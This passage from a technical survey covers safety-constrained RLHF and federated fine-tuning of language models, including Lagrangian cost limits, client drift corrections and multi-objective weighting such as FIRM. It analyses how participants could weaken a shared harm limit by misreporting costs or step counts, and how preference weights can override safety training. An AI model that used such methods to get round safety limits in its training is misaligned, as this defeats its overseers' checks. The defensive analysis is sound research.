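### A limit on measured harm

The third form of floor needs a way to score harm during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$, which learned from people's judgements of which of two answers was more harmful. Workers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and the training pushed $C$ above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones.

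Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because a model can give so many different answers, and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

The averages run over requests $x$ and the model's answers $y$, and $d$ is the limit. To train a model on this problem, one turns the limit into a price, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

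$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d\big)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the model learns to maximise helpfulness minus $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. When the average cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive and minimising over $\lambda$ means raising it. When the cost is below $d$, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. The simplest update is

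$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

where $\hat C$ is the latest measured average cost and $\eta$ a step size. Dai and colleagues used a variant that updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, and took $\hat C$ from a moving average so that one odd batch of answers would not upset the balance.

Suppose a single trainer in the toy example wants to minimise the helpfulness loss $H$ while keeping the safety loss $S$ at or below 0.08. It minimises $H + \lambda S$, whose optimum is $\theta = 1/(1+\lambda)$, and meets the limit when $\lambda = 1.5$, which gives $\theta = 0.4$. This puts a weight of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$ on safety, the same as before, but now the procedure finds the weight, so nobody has to guess it. If the trainer doubles its helpfulness reward, the multiplier rises to 3 and $\theta$ stays at 0.4. Rescaling a reward therefore doesn't get round a limit on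 harm, as long as the scale of the cost stays fixed.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times in a row, with a limit of 0 the first time and −3 after that. Before each of the last two runs, they attacked the latest model to find new requests that it handled badly. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of this improvement must come from the new data rather than the multiplier. For a fairer comparison, they also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one aim at the expense of the other. GPT-4 judged that even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier.

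All of this depends on the cost model. Dai and colleagues' final cost model classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or harmful. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that a cost model of this kind reacted to alarming words more than to meaning. For example, it scored an answer recommending a locksmith as unsafe when a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock. They attribute part of the problem to the training data, in which five answers to one request give ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels. The ranking can therefore push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because the other answers were safer. Their replacement, trained on safety labels alone, agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

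The three clients therefore need to agree on a cost model as well as a value for $d$. If the cost model treats every mention of a lethal dose as harmful, the hospital's doctors will get refusals however carefully the group sets $d$.

### Oscillation and its remedies

The multiplier $\lambda$ and the model each respond to changes in the other with a delay. While the model is below the safety minimum, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and by the time the model is safe enough, $\lambda$ may be too large. If so, the model refuses too much, $\lambda$ falls, and harmful answers return.

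*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the problem with a simple game. One player chooses $x$ to maximise the product $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The balance point is (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they circle this point and move about 0.5% further from it with each step. The standard guarantee covers only the average of all their positions. That is little help with a language model, because a developer deploys the last version, and averaging the parameters of versions from different stages of training doesn't necessarily average their behaviour.

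Their remedy is to take a trial step for both the model and the multiplier, then go back and take the real step using the values that the trial step reached. In the simple game, this replaces the 0.5% growth with shrinkage of about 0.5% per step. Li and colleagues prove that the last version converges to the optimum if the method can choose answer probabilities freely. For a real network, they prove only that it gets close, and the remaining gap depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Both results assume that some model satisfies every limit with some margin.

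Pandit and colleagues drop the adjustable multiplier and use a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d\big)$$

A model can gain at most the full range of the reward by breaking the limit, so the best model under this penalty exceeds the limit by no more than that range divided by $\lambda$. This bound applies to the optimum, which training may not reach, and their experiments used a moderate penalty chosen without knowing the reward's range. A fixed penalty also brings back the scale problem. In the toy example with a single trainer, a penalty of 1.5 is just enough to hold the model at 0.4, but if the trainer doubles its helpfulness reward, the model moves to 0.571, with a safety loss of 0.163.

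Another option is to choose $\lambda$ after training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged, generate several answers to each request and keep the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. In the idealised version of this problem, the average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search on a small calibration set of requests finds the right value without oscillation. The result may not hold if users' requests differ from those in the calibration set. A group could use this method with a merged model, but each client receives its own copy, and the software firm could leave out the selection step.

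### One multiplier for all clients

Nobody appears to have tested a limit on harmful answers in federated training of a language model. The pieces exist, though, and a server could run one shared multiplier as follows:

1. The clients agree on a cost model, a limit $d$, a step size $\eta$ and a maximum value for $\lambda$.
2. At the start of a round, the server sends out the merged model and the current $\lambda$.
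3. Before training, each client has the merged model answer a sample of its own requests, scores the answers with the cost model and reports the average cost.
4. Each client trains on its own objective minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
5. The server merges the updates, averages the reports, and raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the difference from $d$.

The maximum in the first step stops a faulty measurement from increasing $\lambda$ without limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar cap for a single model. Each client reports only one number, which uses almost no bandwidth. Secure aggregation could hide the individual reports, since the server needs only their average.

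In the toy example, the safety loss serves as the cost, and each client minimises $L_k + \lambda S$. With the original weights, no floor on them and a step size of 4, the procedure runs like this if clients train to their optima in every round:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Parameter | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.427 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.412 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.406 | 0.082 |
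| Limit | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.080 |

If the firm doubles its helpfulness reward, $\lambda$ settles at about 0.53 instead of 0.33, and the model still ends up at 0.4. The model meets the limit even if the firm ignores $\lambda$ in its own training, provided it reports costs honestly. In that case $\lambda$ rises to 1.33, and the bank and the hospital, which followed the rules, have to make up the whole difference by training much more cautiously.

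False reports are much more damaging, because they corrupt the measurement that everything else depends on. If the firm always reports a cost of zero, the average of the three reports is two thirds of the true safety loss, and the multiplier stops rising when the true loss is 0.12. Real cost models also give negative scores, which makes lying more effective. A report of −0.045 from the firm in the first round would bring the average just below 0.08, and $\lambda$ would stay at zero. A client can also report too high a cost. If the bank reported 0.24 in every round, the average could not fall to 0.08 until the true loss was zero, so the model would drift towards refusing everything, or as far as the cap on $\lambda$ allowed.

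The server could use the median report, which one liar among three clients can't move far if the honest reports agree. But the server would then also ignore an honest client whose requests really do draw out more harmful answers. It would be better for the server to measure harm itself. It holds the merged model, so it can score the model's answers to a shared list of requests. The clients' reports would then be useful mainly for harms that the list misses, and a large gap between those reports and the server's measurement would be a reason to investigate.

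Similar loops have worked for other kinds of limit. In *CAFL-L* (Zheng and Fu, 2025), a server adjusted four multipliers based on clients' reports of energy use, communication, memory and temperature. When a multiplier rose, clients trained fewer layers, took fewer steps or compressed their updates more. To keep the multipliers steady, the server left each one unchanged while usage was within a band around its budget, called a dead zone. In a simulation with 16 clients and a very small language model (1.5 million parameters), the method met every budget except energy. Energy use was 1.35 against a limit of 1.20, compared with 4.52 under FedAvg, while the model's validation loss rose from 1.93 to 2.10. The resource figures were calculated from formulas, so clients couldn't misreport their usage.

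### Fairness limits, the nearest tested case

The closest federated test of a limit on a model's behaviour concerns fairness in ordinary classifiers. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the rate of a given prediction can differ between groups, such as men and women. It sets one limit for all clients' combined data and another for each client's own data. In each round, each client calculates its contribution to the overall gap and sends it to the server, which adds up the contributions and updates a shared multiplier. Each client also keeps a private multiplier for its local limit. This is nearly the procedure described above, with a fairness gap in place of the cost.

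The method greatly reduced the gaps but often missed the limits. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending that the researchers split between two clients, FedAvg had a gap of 0.277 overall and 0.359 at the worse client. Training with both limits reduced these gaps to 0.041 and 0.073, but accuracy fell from 69.7% to 61.2%. The paper gives the limits as 0.01 for this comparison but lists the same results under limits of zero in another table. Even against limits of 0.01, the gaps on test data were several times too large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to the finite sample of data, since a model can meet a limit in training and then exceed it on new cases.

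There is a known remedy for this in the training of single language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train under a stricter limit than the one they need, then run a safety test on requests that they held back. The test uses an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

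Here $\bar C$ is the average cost on $m$ held-back requests, $s$ the standard deviation and $t$ a constant of about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. For example, with an average of −0.3, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of zero, the bound is −0.04 with 1,000 requests, which passes, but 0.07 with 500, which fails. After a failure, a group could return to the previous merged model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores on similar requests, so it does not protect against a poor cost model or an unusual attack.

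FedFACT also addressed an easier problem than the bank, the hospital and the software firm face. During training, each FedFACT client's final classifier combined the shared model with a local one, so the client could meet its local limits partly through its own model. The three clients here have to meet all their limits with one model.

### Limits on the average, per client and per type of harm

A model can meet a limit on its average safety cost and still give many unsafe answers. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and found it in a model whose average cost was below the limit while nearly half its answers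 were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make that model safer, because it already met the limit.

Their solution is to penalise the average of $\max(0, C)$ instead of the average of $C$, so that a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. In experiments with Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, this reduced the number of unsafe answers. A federated server could adopt it without changing the procedure, by asking each client to report the average of $\max(0, C)$. This would also make lying harder, because no client could report a negative cost.

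Compensation can happen between clients as well. If the average cost is −4 on the bank's requests, −3 on the hospital's and 5 on the firm's, the overall average is −0.67 and the limit holds, while the firm's engineers regularly get harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues' results on Adult, a census dataset divided unevenly among five clients, show how much a limit for each client can add:

| Limits during training | Accuracy | Overall gap | Largest gap at any client |
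|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 85.34% | 0.1596 | 0.2358 |
| Overall only | 82.09% | 0.0122 | 0.0962 |
| Per client only | 81.19% | 0.0208 | 0.0250 |
| Both | 81.19% | 0.0055 | 0.0239 |

With only the overall limit, the worst client's gap was almost eight times the overall gap. Adding limits for each client cut the worst client's gap by three quarters and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

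Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, tested separate limits on a single shared policy. Each client could measure performance only against its own limit and updated its own multiplier, and the server averaged the resulting policies. In simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, a client that trained alone met its own limit but broke the other, while the averaged policy met both. Their bound on the remaining error grows with the number of clients and the number of local steps per round, so a large federation will probably take longer to satisfy separate limits. The server can check the limits using only some of the clients each time. In *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025), the server sends the model to a random sample of clients, collects their losses on small batches and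 updates a multiplier for each client.

Separate limits also give each client a kind of veto. If the hospital counts refusing a question from one of its doctors as a harm, and the bank counts answering the same question as a harm, there may be no model that meets both limits. Both multipliers would then rise until they reached the cap, and the result would depend more on the cap than on the limits.

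Combining types of harm raises a similar problem. Dai and colleagues' workers checked each answer against 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, but the cost model learned from a single label that covered all of them. Suppose a model has an average cost of −5 in 13 categories and 6 in financial crime. If all categories are equally common in the test, its overall average is −4.2. That would satisfy even the stricter limit of −3, but the bank could hardly accept the model. Li and colleagues' method allows a separate limit and multiplier for each aim, so each type of harm could have its own.

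However, every extra limit needs its own measurements. Three clients and 14 categories make 42 combinations, so 1,000 test requests would leave about 24 for each. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 1.0 for one combination, compared with 0.16 for the overall average. Many of the multipliers would then change mostly because of noise. The three clients would probably do better with a limit on the average of $\max(0, C)$ over all requests and separate limits for the few harms that matter most to them, such as fraud for the bank, each with several hundred test requests.

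## Keeping local training from drifting apart

During the local steps of a round, each client's copy of the model moves towards that client's own optimum instead of the group's. Because of this client drift, the merged model can fail to reflect the objective weights, client weights and safety floor that the clients agreed on. It can also become less safe, even if every client follows the rules.

Drift can occur even with two clients and one parameter. As before, 0 is the safest setting and 1 the most helpful. A cautious client minimises $2\theta^2$ and a permissive one $(\theta-1)^2/2$, so the average of their losses is lowest at 0.2. If each client takes one step of size 0.1 per round, the merged model settles at 0.2. With ten steps per round it settles at 0.396, and if both clients train to their optima before every merge, it settles at 0.5. At equal distances from their optima, the cautious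 client's loss is four times as steep, so a single step moves its parameter four times as far. But a client stops moving once it reaches its optimum, however steep its loss, so long local training removes this advantage.

FedAvg can limit the drift by taking smaller steps. With ten steps of size 0.01, the model settles at 0.222, but each round closes only 22% of the remaining distance instead of 82%. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proved that some slowdown is unavoidable. For certain simple bowl-shaped losses, FedAvg with two or more local steps still has an error at least on the order of $G^2/R^2$ after $R$ rounds, where $G$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. This holds even if every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly.

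### More local steps mean more influence

Drift gets worse when clients take different numbers of local training steps. Suppose one client trains for safety and has its optimum at 0, while another trains for helpfulness and has its optimum at 1. Their losses are equally steep and the server counts them equally, so the shared model should settle at 0.5. Each step closes 10% of the distance to the client's optimum, but the safety client takes one step per round and the helpfulness client takes ten.

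From a shared model at $\theta$, the safety-minded client ends the round at $0.9\,\theta$. The other client starts at a distance of $1-\theta$ from its optimum and ends with $0.9^{10} = 0.349$ of that distance left. The average of the two is

$$\theta' = \tfrac12\big[\,0.9\,\theta + 1 - 0.349\,(1-\theta)\,\big] = 0.326 + 0.624\,\theta$$

The model stops changing when $\theta' = \theta$, which gives $\theta = 0.326/0.376 = 0.867$. Its safety loss, $\theta^2/2$, is then three times its value at $\theta = 0.5$. More rounds don't help, because repeated merging takes the model to this point.

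The same calculation works for any number of clients. If client $k$ has client weight $p_k$, optimum $a_k$ and $\tau_k$ local steps that each close a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the model settles at

$$\theta^* = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, s_k\, a_k}{\sum_k p_k\, s_k}, \qquad s_k = 1-(1-\eta)^{\tau_k}$$

When the step size is very small, $s_k$ is nearly proportional to $\tau_k$, so a client that takes ten times as many steps has about ten times the influence. The example would then settle at 10/11, or 0.909. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this result in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*. They also showed more generally that when clients do unequal amounts of local work, FedAvg minimises a different weighted sum of their losses from the one the group chose.

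Clients can easily end up doing unequal amounts of work. If the hospital, the bank and the software firm each make one pass over their 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 examples in batches of 20, they take 100, 150 and 250 steps. FedAvg also weights clients by dataset size, so size counts twice. For small steps, client weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become effective weights of about 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66. With the objective weights on harmlessness given at the start (0.5, 0.8 and 0.2), the merged weight on harmlessness falls from 0.44 to 0.37. If rounds have a time limit instead, the client with the fastest hardware gains influence. Giving every client the same number of steps avoids both problems, but the others must then wait for the slowest client.

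### What FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD correct

FedProx holds each client near the shared model. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to the client's own loss $F_k$:

$$F_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^t\|^2$$

where $\theta^t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull. They also let slow clients return unfinished work. Servers often drop such clients, which can bias the model if the slow clients have unusual data. In the example, dropping the safety-minded client because it managed only one step would send the model all the way to 1.

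FedNova, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, corrects for unequal work directly. The server divides each update $\Delta_k$ by the number of steps behind it, averages the results and multiplies by the average number of steps:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \Big(\sum_k p_k \tau_k\Big)\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}$$

SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of every local step. Each client keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and the client steps along

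$$g_k(\theta) - c_k + c$$

instead of its own gradient $g_k(\theta)$. After the round, the client can set $c_k$ to the average of the gradients it has just computed. In the example with unequal steepness, the slopes at the joint optimum of 0.2 are 0.8 for the cautious client and −0.8 for the permissive one. With exact estimates, $c$ is zero and the corrected slopes are $4\theta-0.8$ and $\theta-0.2$. Both are zero at 0.2, so neither client has a reason to leave the joint optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction in the same way, as the one that makes all clients converge to the same point.

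The table applies the methods to the example with unequal work. In every row except the first, one client takes one step and the other takes ten.

| Method | Where the model settles | Remaining distance closed per round |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one step each | 0.500 | 10% |
| FedAvg | 0.867 | 38% |
| FedProx, $\mu = 1$ | 0.817 | 27% |
| FedProx, $\mu = 9$ | 0.500 | 10% |
| FedNova | 0.394 | 45% |
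| FedNova, steps of 1% | 0.489 | 5% |
| SCAFFOLD with exact estimates | 0.500 | 38% |

FedProx with a moderate penalty hardly helps. With $\mu = 9$ it reaches 0.5, but only because the penalty cancels the client's slope after the first step, so the other nine steps don't change the model. This matches Wang and colleagues' analysis, in which a stronger penalty reduces the bias but slows training. FedNova overshoots slightly towards safety. The ten-step client's later steps are shorter because it is closer to its optimum, so dividing by ten gives it too little weight. The error shrinks with smaller steps, and Wang and colleagues' proof that FedNova reaches the right objective assumes small steps.

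Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, divided very unevenly among 16 simulated clients. In one test, every client made two passes over its data per round, which took from 16 to 408 steps depending on the client. In the other, the number of passes varied randomly between two and five. Each figure is the test accuracy after 100 rounds.

| Method | Two passes | Two to five passes |
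|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| FedProx | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| FedNova | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| FedNova with FedProx's penalty | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | not reported | 74.7% |

In this experiment, FedProx was no better than FedAvg, although Li, Sahu and colleagues had found it 22 percentage points more accurate on average in their most heterogeneous tests. Karimireddy and colleagues also found no theoretical advantage for FedProx over FedAvg when the clients' optima are close together. SCAFFOLD performed well here when clients did unequal amounts of work, but Wang and colleagues saw a closely related method diverge in a simulation when the number of steps varied randomly. These results are for image classifiers, so they don't show how much any of the methods would change a language model's refusals.

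SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic in both directions and requires clients to keep their estimates between rounds, which is easy for a bank but impractical for a phone that takes part once. All three methods are compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only sums, but FedNova depends on clients reporting their step counts honestly. If the client training for helpfulness takes ten steps and reports one, the model goes back to 0.867.

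*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* points out that these corrections all still minimise an average of the clients' losses, which can leave the model performing poorly for some clients. Its method therefore combines a drift correction with client weights that favour those for which the model performs worst.

### Small drift can hide a large bias

A server can measure drift as the distance between the clients' models and their average, but a small distance is not proof of a good merge. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, argue that one should first name the joint operation that local training is meant to reproduce, such as a step down the gradient of the shared loss, and then measure how far the merged update departs from it. They split the departure into a bias $b_t$, which is its average, and a variance $v_t$, which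 is the scatter around that average. For a shared loss $f$ with smoothness constant $L$, a step size $h$ and $T$ rounds, they show that

$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(f_{\text{start}} - f_{\min})}{hT} \;+\; \text{average of } \|b_t\|^2 \;+\; Lh \cdot \text{average of } v_t$$

Smaller steps shrink the variance term but not the bias term, so random noise in the clients' updates is less worrying than a small error that always points the same way.

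Adaptive optimisers can cause such an error. These methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, rescale each gradient according to the size of past gradients. Suppose the two equally steep clients are at the joint optimum of 0.5, where their slopes are 0.5 and −0.5 and cancel. If the first client's optimiser multiplies its slope by 1 and the second's by 2, the average slope is −0.25, and the model moves towards helpfulness. It comes to rest at 0.667. This happens even with one step per round and exact gradients, so it isn't client drift in the usual sense. Sun and Tao show that the error equals the covariance between the clients' scaling factors and their gradients:

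$$\sum_k p_k P_k g_k - \bar P\,\bar g = \sum_k p_k\,(P_k-\bar P)(g_k-\bar g)$$

Here $P_k$ is client $k$'s scaling, $g_k$ is its gradient, and bars denote averages over the clients. The error is zero if all clients use the same scaling or have the same gradients.

They tested this on 20 artificial problems with 12 clients each. When every client used separate scaling, an average of 45% of the initial gap to the best possible loss remained after 100 rounds. Replacing half of the local scaling with a common one cut this to 6%, and replacing all of it eliminated the gap. But sharing too much can hurt. In an earlier image-recognition study that Sun and Tao review, clients mixed their own scaled direction with the shared model's previous movement. Accuracy was 34.1% with only the client's own direction, 41.9% when that direction made up 5% of the mix, and 29.5% when it made up 1%. The drop at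 1% was probably because the shared direction was out of date.

Another study in the review shows why distance between models is a poor measure of success. In FedInit, each client starts the round slightly away from the shared model, in the direction opposite to where it ended the last round. Moving the start by 10% of that earlier offset lowered the final drift from 0.855 to 0.760 and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.0%. Moving it equally far in the other direction also lowered the drift, to 0.815, but reduced accuracy to 67.5%. Similarly, the bank, the hospital and the software firm could see their updates become more alike from round to round while the merged model gets worse at refusing. They would need to test the model's answers as well as track its parameters.

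### Balancing several objectives with MGDA

So far each client has followed one gradient. A client that trains with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness has two, and must decide how to combine them at every step. One option is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012. Askin, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe it as choosing the step that gives the least improved objective as much improvement as possible. For small steps this is the same as finding the objective weights $w_j$ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

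$$\min_w \Big\|\sum_j w_j\, g_j\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0,\;\; \sum_j w_j = 1$$

FedMGDA+ solves the same kind of problem with clients' updates in place of the gradients $g_j$. With two objectives, the solution depends only on three inner products, $G_{11} = g_1\cdot g_1$, $G_{22} = g_2\cdot g_2$ and $G_{12} = g_1\cdot g_2$:

$$w_1 = \frac{G_{22}-G_{12}}{G_{11}+G_{22}-2G_{12}}$$

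with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For example, let the helpfulness gradient have length 2 and the harmlessness gradient length 1, at right angles to each other. Helpfulness then gets a weight of 0.2 and harmlessness 0.8, and a small step raises both rewards at the same rate. If the client doubles its helpfulness reward, the weight on helpfulness drops to 0.06. With fixed objective weights, doubling a reward makes it count more, so MGDA removes that way of getting round a safety floor. But it also means that the weights follow from the shape of the rewards at each moment, and nobody has chosen them.

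In a federation, either the server or the clients can do this calculation. In FSMGDA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, each client trains separately for every objective and sends back one update per objective. The server then averages these updates and computes the weights. Askin and colleagues criticise FSMGDA because the amount of data each client uploads grows with the number of objectives, and because the separate training runs cause more drift than a single run would.

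Their own method, FedCMOO, also has the server set the weights, but clients train only once per round:

1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each client computes one gradient for each objective, compresses the set to the size of a single model and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients, computes one set of objective weights and sends it to all the clients.
4. Each client takes its local steps on the same weighted sum of objectives.
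5. Each client returns one update, and the server averages the updates.

The main argument for common weights is that all clients train for the same mix of objectives, so noise in one client's gradients can't push it towards a different trade-off. A variant also lets users specify the ratio they want between the final losses. Because the server sets the weights, it could apply an agreed minimum weight for harmlessness before sending them out, although a client could still ignore the weights it receives.

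Nourzad and colleagues object that FedCMOO needs an extra exchange with the server, that compression takes a lot of computation and adds errors, and that the weights become stale during local training. The extra communication and computation matter less with adapters. In the set-up described at the start, where an adapter had 4.2 million parameters, sending two uncompressed gradients would add 8.4 million numbers per client per round, a tiny fraction of the model's 6.7 billion parameters. The server would then need only the sum of the gradients, so secure aggregation could hide the individual ones. With two or three objectives, the stale weights are probably the stronger objection.

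### Disagreement drift and FIRM

FIRM, Nourzad and colleagues' method, moves the calculation to the clients. At each local step, a client uses every reward model to score its model's answers to a batch of requests, then computes one gradient per objective. It chooses its own objective weights and takes a step along the combined gradient. After $K$ steps it sends its adapter to the server, which averages all the adapters equally. The upload doesn't grow with the number of objectives, and the objective weights are always up to date.

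Plain MGDA causes trouble here, because small errors in the gradients can change its weights completely. Every client sees different requests, so clients can arrive at very different weights even if they have the same goals and the same kind of data. Nourzad and colleagues call the result disagreement drift. Their remedy is to add a penalty on unequal weights:

$$\min_w \Big\|\sum_j w_j\, g_j\Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_j w_j^2$$

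The penalty is smallest when all weights are equal, so $\beta$ pulls the weights towards the middle. With two objectives, the solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{G_{22}-G_{12}+\beta}{G_{11}+G_{22}-2G_{12}+2\beta}$$

Take two clients whose gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness are nearly parallel:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{11}$, $G_{22}$, $G_{12}$ | 1.00, 1.02, 1.00 | 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 |
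| Weight on helpfulness, $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on helpfulness, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The two clients nearly agree with the penalty, whereas without it one trains only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness. The paper defines the penalty in two ways, and its implementation uses $\beta/2$, which would give 0.64 and 0.36. It also first divides the inner products by the average of $G_{11}$ and $G_{22}$, so that a given $\beta$ has the same effect regardless of the gradients' lengths.

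The swing in the weights affects training less than its size suggests, because following either of two nearly parallel gradients moves the model in almost the same direction. The inner products in the table can come from gradients that differ by only 1% between the clients. In that case, the clients' combined updates differ by 14% of their length without the penalty and by 2.3% with it. MGDA therefore magnifies the noise, and the penalty removes most of the magnification, but the clients' updates point in similar directions even without it.

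Merging reduces the effect further. In this example, adding the penalty changes the average of the two updates by only 0.4%, because one client's excess weight on helpfulness offsets the other's excess on harmlessness. If the clients had identical gradients, the differences in weights would cancel exactly. As with adaptive scaling, the remaining error is a covariance, here between the clients' weights and their gradients. Disagreement should therefore do the most damage when local models move apart over many steps or when clients have different gradients, as the bank and the software firm would.

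A lemma in the paper bounds how far the weights of two clients $c$ and $c'$ can differ:

$$\|w^{c}-w^{c'}\| \;\le\; \frac{4RM}{\beta}\,\max_j \|g_j^{c}-g_j^{c'}\|$$

Here $M$ is the number of objectives and $R$ is the length of the longest gradient. Doubling $\beta$ halves the bound. The bound is very loose as a numerical estimate. In the example it is 1.61, while the actual difference is 0.24 and no two sets of weights can differ by more than 1.41.

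### The convergence bound

Nourzad and colleagues use the lemma to bound how far training remains from Pareto stationarity, the point where no small step improves every objective. With $T$ training steps of size $\eta$, $N$ clients and $b$ requests per batch, the average squared length of the combined gradient is at most of the order of the sum of these terms:

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
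|---|---|---|
| $\log T/(\eta T)$ | Unfinished training | More steps |
| $1/(Nb)$ | Random choice of requests | More clients or larger batches |
| $\sqrt{\zeta_{\text{approx}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}}$ | Errors in predicting future rewards | A better predictor |
| $\zeta^2$ | Real differences between clients' gradients | Nothing in the method |
| $\eta^2K^2$ | Ordinary client drift | Fewer or smaller local steps |
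| $\dfrac{M^{3/2}}{\beta\sqrt b}\,\eta K$ | Disagreement drift | Larger $\beta$, larger batches, fewer or smaller local steps |

Going from two objectives to three raises the last term by a factor of 1.84. As printed, it also implies that a large enough batch would eliminate disagreement drift. But the derivation in the appendix arrives at a sum, not a product:

$$\frac{M^{3/2}}{\beta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt b} + \eta K + \zeta + \dots\Big)$$

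where the dots stand for the prediction errors. In this version, larger batches remove only the first part. The clients' real differences $\zeta$ remain, and dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies them. This weaker result is the safer one to rely on. It suggests that a group with strongly conflicting clients can't count on bigger batches to keep them together.

The theorem also covers a simplified algorithm, in which a method that is easier to analyse replaces PPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in the experiments, and each client blends its new objective weights with its previous ones. A larger $\beta$ is not always better. As $\beta$ grows, every client ends up with equal weights, which removes the disagreement but also removes MGDA's assurance that each step helps every objective.

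### Steering the weights with preferences

FIRM can also use the penalty to give some objectives more weight than others. It replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate penalty of $1/p_j$ for each objective $j$, where $p_j$ is the importance the group gives that objective. If harmlessness has an importance of 4 and helpfulness 1, and their gradients are nearly parallel as above, harmlessness gets a weight of about 0.8.

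That figure isn't guaranteed, because MGDA gives more weight to helpfulness when the harmlessness gradient is much longer than the helpfulness gradient. If the squared lengths are 1.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, and the gradients are at right angles, the same 4-to-1 preference gives harmlessness a weight of only 0.34.

In the experiments, a higher preference for one objective raised the final model's reward on that objective. Nourzad and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether it is acceptable to shoot someone who breaks in. The model that favoured harmlessness said no and suggested calling the police. The balanced model recommended asking a lawyer, and the one that favoured helpfulness began with "Certainly, you can shoot them" before adding warnings. This is a single prompt, but changing the preference was enough to override part of the starting model's safety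 training. Nourzad and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could use the mechanism to make the model less safe.

### FIRM's experiments

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with rank-16 adapters. Eight simulated clients trained for 16 rounds on unevenly divided requests from HH-RLHF. Two public reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ was 0.01.

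FIRM achieved higher and steadier helpfulness than FedCMOO, with similar harmlessness. FedCMOO's weights swung back and forth. Nourzad and colleagues attribute this to the server repeatedly overcorrecting based on stale information. They ran FedCMOO without compression, so compression errors can't explain the gap.

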